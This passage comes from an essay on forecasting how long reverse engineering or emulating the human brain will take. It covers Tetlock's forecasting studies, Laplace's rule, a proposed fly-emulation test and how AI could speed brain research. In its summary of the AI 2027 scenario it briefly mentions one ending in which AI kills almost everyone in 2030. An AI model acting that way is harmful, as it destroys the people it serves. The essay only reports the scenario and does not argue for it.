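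The most careful test of long forecasts is *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024). It scored predictions that the psychologist Philip Tetlock had collected in 1988 and 1997, whose outcomes were known by 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 gave the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The second group also answered 40 questions about whether countries' borders would change.

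Tetlock and colleagues used the Brier score, which is

(f − x)²,

where f is the probability that someone gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, specialists had an average error score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the others. The specialists also beat a formula that used the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, so expertise gave no advantage. Both kinds of forecast got worse with distance, but errors grew 2.5 times as fast for borders. If the fitted curves continued, border forecasts would, soon after 50 years, be no better than answering 50% every time, while nuclear forecasts would still be better than that after a century.

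So some forecasts are useful after 25 years. But Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a chance of being right. They acknowledge that their samples were small and that participants spent only about a minute on each country. People could also score well by recognising that most countries would stay as they were, which is a different task from predicting when somebody will do something for the first time.

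The nuclear-war question from 1997 is a closer match, because no country had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Specialists on nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 11% for the next 25 years, and the others gave 18%. No such war happened, so the specialists scored better. For the next 100 years, however, the two groups gave almost the same probability, 40% and 42%, so specialist knowledge no longer made much difference to the forecasts. Nobody can fully score the 50-year forecasts until 2047, or the 100-year forecasts until 2097.

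None of these studies tests forecasts that look centuries ahead. The longest forecasts that Tetlock and colleagues could score in full covered 25 years, and the AI database goes back only to 1950.

One of their findings could still matter for longer forecasts. When people moved from 5 years to 10 and 25, they usually raised their probabilities too little. If an event has the same probability f every year, the chance that it happens within T years is

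1 − (1 − f)ᵀ.

If reverse engineering the brain has a 1% chance of success each year, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after 69 years and 63% after a century. With a yearly chance of about 0.35%, reaching 50% would take 200 years. Someone who thinks success is very unlikely in any given year may therefore say "centuries" when their own beliefs imply a wait of several decades.

### Promises that came due too soon

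In July 2009 Henry Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that his team could build a human brain within ten years. He was then leading the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, and later led the Human Brain Project. The European Union launched that project in 2013 with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the project's narrow aims and its management. The project reorganised the following year, and Markram lost control of it.

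The Human Brain Project cost about €600 million and ended in 2023. It produced detailed brain atlases and computing tools for researchers, but no simulated human brain. Blue Brain's best-known result, from 2015, was a model of about 31,000 neurons in a rat's cortex, whereas a human brain has about 86 billion neurons.

Markram's ten-year promise failed under any demanding interpretation. Even if he meant only a running network with 86 billion neurons, that came five years late, when researchers at Fudan University built one with connections guessed from an MRI scan. The project received less money than planned but was not severely underfunded, so its failure is fair evidence that ten years was much too short.

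Kurzweil's dates are harder to judge because others often misquote them. In 2010 Myers attacked him for saying that scientists would reverse engineer the brain within a decade. Kurzweil replied that he had said two decades, and that he meant understanding the brain's basic principles of operation. His forecast was therefore for about 2030.

Newspapers also often say that Kurzweil predicted mind uploading by 2045. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, 2045 is the date of the singularity, when he expected machine intelligence to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of writing. He expected uploading earlier, and called the end of the 2030s a conservative projection. None of these dates has passed, so none of these predictions has failed yet.

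Armstrong and colleagues checked some of Kurzweil's older predictions by asking nine volunteers to judge 172 statements about 2009 from a book he published in 1999. Anything that had come true by 2011 counted as true. Of the statements they judged, the volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and couldn't classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. But Kurzweil scored himself 102 out of 108 in one review and 127 out of 147 in another, which suggests that he doesn't learn much from his mistakes.

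This record mainly covers forecasts of how people would use computers ten years later, which depended heavily on a reliable trend in computing power. Nobody has shown that a similar trend leads to an understanding of the brain.

### Forecasts that were much too long

Sixty-nine days before the Wright brothers flew, the New York Times mocked attempts to build a flying machine. Its editorial of 9 October 1903 suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might manage it in one million to ten million years.

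Journalists wrote the editorial as a joke, two days after a well-funded machine had fallen into the Potomac River. They based their forecast on how long birds had taken to evolve wings, which has little to do with how long engineers need. Wilbur Wright knew more about the problem than almost anyone alive, and he made a similar mistake. He later admitted telling his brother in 1901 that people wouldn't fly for fifty years, two years before he helped to solve the problem.

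Forecasts about AI have been both too optimistic and too pessimistic. In 1955 the organisers of a workshop at Dartmouth College thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Ten years later the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus correctly predicted that such optimism would fade, and explained why ambiguous language would give computers so much trouble. But he also wrongly suggested that digital computers might be near their limit. Armstrong and colleagues point out that anyone comparing credentials at the time would have wrongly trusted the Dartmouth scientists over Dreyfus.

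We can't tell from stories like these which error is more common. People remember the 1903 editorial because it was absurd and somebody proved it wrong within weeks. Few remember sensible forecasts that came true, such as Stevenson and Kording's 2011 prediction that physiologists would soon record 1,000 neurons at once.

The bias is especially severe for long forecasts. Suppose that in 1900 someone had listed 1,000 imaginary inventions and correctly judged that each had a 50% chance of taking more than 200 years, with the same chance of success every year. By 2026 about 350 of them would exist. Those 350 would look like mistakes because they took much less than 200 years, and nobody could yet count the other 650 as successes, so the forecaster would seem unreliable even though every judgment was correct.

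A ten-year forecast, by contrast, can fail publicly while the person who made it is still active, so the well-known failed forecasts about the brain tend to be optimistic ones. A fair test would need a complete set of old forecasts, chosen before anyone knew the outcomes, and would have to wait until all of them came due.

### What does the time already spent imply?

Without a good track record, a forecaster can start from how long people have already tried. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this in the eighteenth century. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, θ, and assume at the start that every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n years without success, small values of θ are more plausible than large ones, with a probability density of (n + 1)(1 − θ)ⁿ. Averaging over them gives

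chance of no success in the next m years = (n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

The median further wait is therefore n + 1 years. If people have failed for a long time, the rule predicts that they will probably keep failing for about as long again.

One possible starting point is 1952, when Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for how a neuron produces a spike. Another is 1888, when Santiago Ramón y Cajal published evidence that the brain consists of separate cells. The table adds an earlier and a later date.

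| Counting from | Years without success by 2026 | Median further wait | Chance of more than 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1665, Steno proposes taking the brain apart like a machine | 361 | 362 years | 64% |
| 1888, Cajal's evidence for separate cells | 138 | 139 years | 41% |
| 1952, Hodgkin and Huxley's equations | 74 | 75 years | 27% |
| 2013, start of the Human Brain Project | 13 | 14 years | 7% |

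All four dates are defensible and the rule provides no way to choose among them, but the results range from 14 years to 362. Somebody who wants to argue for centuries can start with Steno, while an optimist can say that nobody seriously tried before 2013.

It also ignores progress, counting a year in the 1890s, when Cajal was drawing neurons by hand, as much as a year in which researchers map a fly's whole nervous system. One way to correct for this is to count work instead of years. Suppose research effort has grown by 4% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. Then all the work since 1952 amounts to about 24 years at today's rate. Even if effort stopped growing now, the median wait would fall from 75 years to about 25, and the chance of more than 200 years would fall from 27% to 11%. Starting in 1888 would make almost no difference, because so little of the work happened before 1952.

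But this correction assumes that doubling the number of researchers doubles the chance of success, which may be false if they are all waiting for the same idea. Laplace's rule also starts from the strange assumption that the first trial has a 50% chance of success. Nobody in 1952 thought there was an even chance of reverse engineering the brain within a year. And because the rule makes success certain in the long run, it can't be used to assess the "if ever" half of the forecast.

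Laplace's rule is still a useful check on very confident forecasters. With the two middle dates, the probability of a wait of more than 200 years is 27% or 41%, depending on which date is used. A forecaster who knew only how long people had tried should neither dismiss a wait of centuries nor confidently expect one.

### Testing the forecast on a fly

We can't wait two hundred years to find out who is right, but people who disagree about the human brain often disagree about nearer events too. One such event might be a validated fly emulation by 2034, the end of the three-to-eight-year estimate. As an illustration, someone who expects human emulation in decades might give it a 70% chance, while someone who expects centuries might give it 10%.

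If the emulation succeeds, the evidence favours the "decades" view by 0.70 / 0.10, or seven to one. If it fails, the evidence favours the "centuries" view by 0.90 / 0.30, or three to one. The table shows how each result should change the beliefs of someone who thinks one of the two views must be right.

| Probability of the "decades" view now | If the fly emulation succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
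| 20% | 64% | 8% |
| 50% | 88% | 25% |
| 80% | 97% | 57% |

The result would therefore change most people's estimates a lot within eight years. If the test failed, someone at 50% would have good reason to expect a long wait, and a determined optimist would have to become much less certain.

Failure is weaker evidence if the work might not be funded. If both sides see only a 50% chance of proper funding, and no chance of success without it, their probabilities of success fall to 35% and 5%. Success still counts seven to one against "centuries", but failure now favours "centuries" by only 0.95 / 0.65, or about 1.5 to one. The two sides could avoid this by agreeing in advance that the test counts only if a project gets a certain amount of money.

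They would also have to agree on what counts as a validated emulation and write down their probabilities before the result. Someone who thinks flies are easy and humans are very hard might expect the human brain to take centuries but give the fly a 50% chance. Success would then favour the "decades" view by only 1.4 to one, and she could reasonably keep her opinion almost unchanged.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend this kind of arrangement for disputes about forecasting itself. Opponents design a test together and say beforehand how much each possible result would change their minds, which makes an unwelcome result harder to explain away. Argument alone may not change their minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) gave specialists and skilled general forecasters four months to discuss threats to humanity, with incentives to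 share their best arguments, and neither group changed the other's views much.

The milestone also has to test the disputed step. Rahnev already thinks a human brain map may come long before uploading, so cheaper mapping wouldn't change his mind. He might change it if a model correctly predicted how a fly would behave in situations the model's builders had never tested.

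## How does progress in AI change the forecast?

Anyone who forecasts brain research in 2100 or 2200 has to assume something about who will do it. If AI systems take over much of the work, the pace of the past fifty years is a poor guide to future progress. Some people reason in the opposite direction and conclude that human-level AI must be centuries away because the brain is so hard to understand.

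### Does human-level AI have to wait for brain research?

The argument for a long wait for human-level AI assumes that nobody can build it without reverse engineering the brain, and that reverse engineering the brain will take centuries. If the first assumption is false, the second doesn't support the conclusion. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves came close to making this argument, but they accepted that people might invent the necessary software from scratch.

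AI developers have since made a lot of progress without a model of the brain. In July 2025, a Google DeepMind system solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. By late 2026, AI systems write software, prove new mathematical results and hold long conversations on most academic subjects. The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, published on the forum LessWrong, was written with the help of a language model, Claude Opus 4.6. Claude wrote most of the appendices, including estimates of what it would cost to scan a human brain, while the memo's author supplied the ideas and heavily edited the main text. Claude didn't replace the researcher, but it did skilled work without anyone first finding out how brains do it.

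One appendix sorts 20 major innovations in deep learning, the method behind most current AI, by how much they drew on neuroscience. Two drew on it heavily: the original idea of an artificial neural network, and convolutional networks, which recognise images. Five had a weak connection to it and thirteen had none, including the transformer, the design used in today's language models. Someone else might choose or classify the innovations differently, so the proportions are rough, but most of the recent ones on the list came from engineering and mathematics.

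People who think present AI systems lack something important can point to how inefficiently those systems learn. The AI forecasters Kokotajlo and Lifland think general-purpose AI systems need more data and computing than people do to learn the same real-world skills, though they call the comparison controversial. Brains also learn continuously, whereas developers usually train an artificial network before using it. The memo allows that deep learning may reach a limit that nobody can pass without an idea from neuroscience, and treats a 20% chance per decade of such a discovery as a generous estimate.

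Even if this reply is right, human-level AI might not have to wait for a reverse-engineered brain, because developers might need only one idea from studying it. Convolutional networks drew on what Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel had discovered about cells in the visual cortex. The networks worked without a full understanding of the brain, which Wiesel thought was still at least a century away. To defend the first premise, someone would have to show that the missing abilities depend on nearly everything about the brain and that engineers can't produce them another way.

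Without that premise, a forecast about the brain has little effect on a forecast about AI. Suppose there is a 5% chance that brain research leads to human-level AI by some date, and an independent 50% chance that engineers get there another way. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.50) = 52.5%.

If the brain turned out to be hopelessly difficult, this would fall only to 50%.

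### What AI already does for brain research

AI has helped most with wiring maps. The most labour-intensive part of making these maps used to be tracing neurons and finding synapses by hand. Jain and Lichtman describe how neural networks learned to do both tasks from images that people had labelled, by picking up the visual patterns of cell membranes and the structures inside cells. Other programs sort neurons into types by their shape and connections. Researchers have also had early success using AI to infer some of a cell's molecular features from electron microscope images, which could fill in part of what a wiring map leaves out.

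Zanichelli and colleagues attribute the falling cost of mapping a neuron to faster microscopes as well as better software, so it is hard to tell how much of the saving is due to AI. AI's effect on proofreading is clearer, since Google's PATHFINDER program reportedly cuts the human work about 80-fold.

An 80-fold saving on proofreading would make a whole mouse brain map about 25 to 38 times cheaper, because the cost of imaging wouldn't change. The Wellcome Trust's 2023 estimate for a mouse was $7 billion to $21 billion for proofreading and $200 million to $300 million for imaging. The saving would cut the total to between about $290 million and $560 million, and imaging would go from less than 3% of the cost to more than half. Even if AI did all the proofreading for free, imaging would still cost $200 million to $300 million.

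AI methods also help researchers fit brain models to data. Newer software can calculate how a small change in each of a model's parameters would affect its errors, then adjust all the parameters together. Zanichelli and colleagues don't report how much time this saves. Better fitting can't make up for the shortage of animals with both a wiring map and recordings of brain activity.

### What AI can't hurry

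Many steps in brain research take a fixed amount of time, however clever the person or program planning them. To scan a human brain with light microscopes, technicians would have to cut it into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre each, according to the memo. They would then soak each block in chemicals, swell it, stain it and image it, which takes four or five days per block.

Laboratories can process many blocks at once, so money can shorten this work even if AI can't. The memo estimates that scanning a brain in one year would take about 16,000 microscopes. No such microscope exists yet, as it would combine the best current optics with the best current sample preparation. Scanning the brain in three months would take four times as many. But chemical preparation would still need several weeks, whatever the budget.

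Working out how neurons change as they learn is likely to be slower. Most current models, including those that Zanichelli and colleagues use to estimate computing needs, leave out long-term learning, so they might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form a lasting memory. To find the rules that govern these changes, researchers could grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and then measure their molecules. The neurons take one to three months to mature, and each can be measured only once because the measurement destroys it. The memo estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need.

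AI could help by choosing the most informative experiments, but it couldn't make the neurons grow faster. It might replace some experiments with simulations of the molecules inside a synapse. At present a simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one, though it yields more information because it records every moment instead of only the last. AI could make the simulations cheaper by finding better algorithms. Some work that AI seems unable to speed up today might therefore be done on computers later, but experimenters would still have to check the simulations against real neurons.

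They would also have to check the finished emulation against real animals. Testing whether an emulated mouse forgets at the normal rate over six months requires data on how much real mice forget in that time. If nobody has collected those data, no amount of computing can shorten the six months needed to collect them.

A faster scanning method might avoid some of these delays, but the memo doubts that even a superintelligent AI would find one. Identifying synapses requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres. Magnetic resonance imaging of a living brain resolves details of about 100 micrometres, which is more than 6,000 times too coarse, and the best light microscopes can image only about a millimetre deep. The memo acknowledges that its search for alternatives was not very thorough.

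Ethical limits are different because people could change them, but AI doesn't remove the reasons for them. The available methods of mapping every synapse destroy the brain, and faster analysis doesn't make experiments on monkeys or people more acceptable. In a passage quoted in the memo, Max Schons lists ethical concerns about human brain tissue among the obstacles that AI won't remove. He expects AI to speed up some steps enormously, but doubts that these gains will multiply across a process with dozens of interdependent steps.

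### Speeding up part of a 200-year programme

A simple calculation shows why the slow steps matter so much. Suppose a research programme would take T years at today's pace, and AI makes a share a of the work s times faster. If the steps have to happen one after another, the new total is

T × (1 − a + a/s).

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a computer program will run if they speed up only part of it. By the same calculation, if AI makes 70% of the work in a 200-year research programme ten times faster, 140 years of work shrink to 14 and the other 60 are unchanged, so the programme takes 74 years. If AI makes 95% of the work ten times faster, 190 years shrink to 19 and the other 10 are unchanged, so the programme takes 29 years.

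| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Ten times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 110 years | 101 years | 100 years |
| 70% | 74 years | 61 years | 60 years |
| 95% | 29 years | 12 years | 10 years |
| 99% | 22 years | 4 years | 2 years |

Better AI makes little difference in the first two rows, because most of the remaining time is already spent on work that AI can't speed up. A forecaster who expects extremely capable AI could therefore still expect a wait of 60 or 100 years, but would have to argue that a large share of the 200 years is unavoidable waiting. The chemistry and cell growth described above take weeks or months each time, so they add up to decades only if researchers have to repeat them a great many times, one after another.

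That could happen. If each experiment takes a year and its result determines what the next one should be, a hundred experiments take a century. But most people who predict centuries argue instead that nobody understands how neurons compute, or how much detail matters. Those problems may belong to the share of the work that AI speeds up if they mainly require thinking, but not if they can be solved only through long series of experiments on living animals. Nobody has measured how the work divides, so the 70% and 95% in the example are only illustrations.

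The calculation also assumes that AI starts helping immediately. If work continues at the old pace for 20 years before the speed-up begins, the two totals rise from 74 to about 87 years and from 29 to about 46 years.

### When do AI forecasters expect human emulation?

The memo forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can) within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10. Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation is the late 2040s, so the memo concludes that AGI will almost certainly come first. Spending as much on brain emulation as is now spent on AI could change the order, but the memo describes this as unlikely.

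The memo then estimates how long human emulation would take if superintelligent AI did all the analysis and planning. It gives 3 to 12 months for learning how neurons work and change, 2 to 4 months for testing the method on mice, and 2 to 4 months for scanning a human brain, which adds up to 7 to 20 months. The memo also gives a very optimistic total of about 6 months, with around $10 billion of equipment, but describes more than a year as more realistic. Its summary gives a longer estimate of several years.

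Even an estimate of several years looks optimistic. The lower figures allow for only one or two attempts at a mouse, and researchers working on the worm kept discovering that they needed kinds of data they hadn't collected. A superintelligent AI might anticipate such problems better than people did, but this has never been tested. Still, the estimate helps show that the known physical steps would take years rather than centuries.

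AI might also make human emulation less attractive to fund. The memo's central estimate is that running one emulation would take about 20,000 Nvidia H100 processors and cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 an hour for a senior professional. The emulation would think one to five times as fast as a human. If other AI systems could do the same work for much less, companies would have little commercial reason to build one. Doctors, scientists and people hoping to survive death might still want emulations, but they might have to find other funding.

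*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in 2025, describes much faster change. It has two endings, and brain uploading is a minor detail in both. In the ending where AI companies slow down to make their systems safer, superintelligence arrives in April 2028. A note on the events of 2029 lists decisions that society will have to make together, including whether people may "upload" their brains and make as many copies of themselves as they like. In the other ending, AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies for later study or revival. Kokotajlo and Lifland add in a note that this arguably means "only a few people actually died."

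Neither ending describes how people or machines learned to scan or emulate a brain. The scenario reflects the belief that superintelligence could make this possible within a few years, but it isn't a separate forecast about neuroscience. Its authors also describe its dates as close to their single most likely outcome, and their median dates for AGI were somewhat later.

The scenario's figures for AI research don't apply to brain research. In the scenario, AI makes progress in AI research 200 times faster by February 2028. That figure already includes the time that experiments take, but those experiments run on computer chips, whereas experiments on mice depend on animals that grow and learn at their usual speed.

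Forecasts of AI progress are uncertain too. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* predicted the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's models for *AI 2027* had. One important reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found that research feedback loops, in which better AI speeds up AI research, were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. This finding is a reason not to count on a sudden jump in the next year or two, but it has little bearing on a forecast for 2200, because the loops have more than 170 years to get stronger.

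### What should a forecast of centuries say about AI?

Someone who predicts that reverse engineering the brain will take 200 years could mean 200 years of research at today's pace, or 200 calendar years after accounting for any speedup from AI. The second claim is much bolder because it implies either that AI won't speed up most of the research over the next two centuries, or that the work would take far longer than 200 years without AI.

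Suppose a forecaster thinks the work would take 200 years at today's pace. She also thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will make 95% of the remaining work ten times faster, starting 20 years from now. These beliefs imply a 60% chance that the work takes about 46 years and a 40% chance that it takes 200. If she forecasts 200 years, she is giving the less likely outcome. Even if AI sped up only 70% of the remaining work, there would be a 60% chance of success in about 87 years.

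She could avoid this by giving both dates, the probability of each, and the share of the work that she thinks AI can't speed up. Others could then revise her forecast as AI improves, without having to guess whether she had already accounted for that improvement.

AI also affects whether the human brain will ever be reverse engineered. It could make human emulation feasible when it would otherwise have been too difficult or expensive. But a catastrophe caused by AI could end human research, so a forecaster needs to decide whether it would count if machines finished the work after people were gone.

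A forecaster also has to decide whether reverse engineering the brain requires people to understand the result. Jain and Lichtman doubt that anyone will find a simple, readable explanation of something as complicated as a brain circuit by analysing it manually. They suggest that understanding a circuit could instead mean being able to simulate its activity, predict what happens when someone silences a neuron or cuts a connection, and generate realistic new wiring diagrams. An AI system might do all three with a model that nobody can follow. That would count as understanding by their definition, but it wouldn't refute a forecast that people will never be able to explain the brain.
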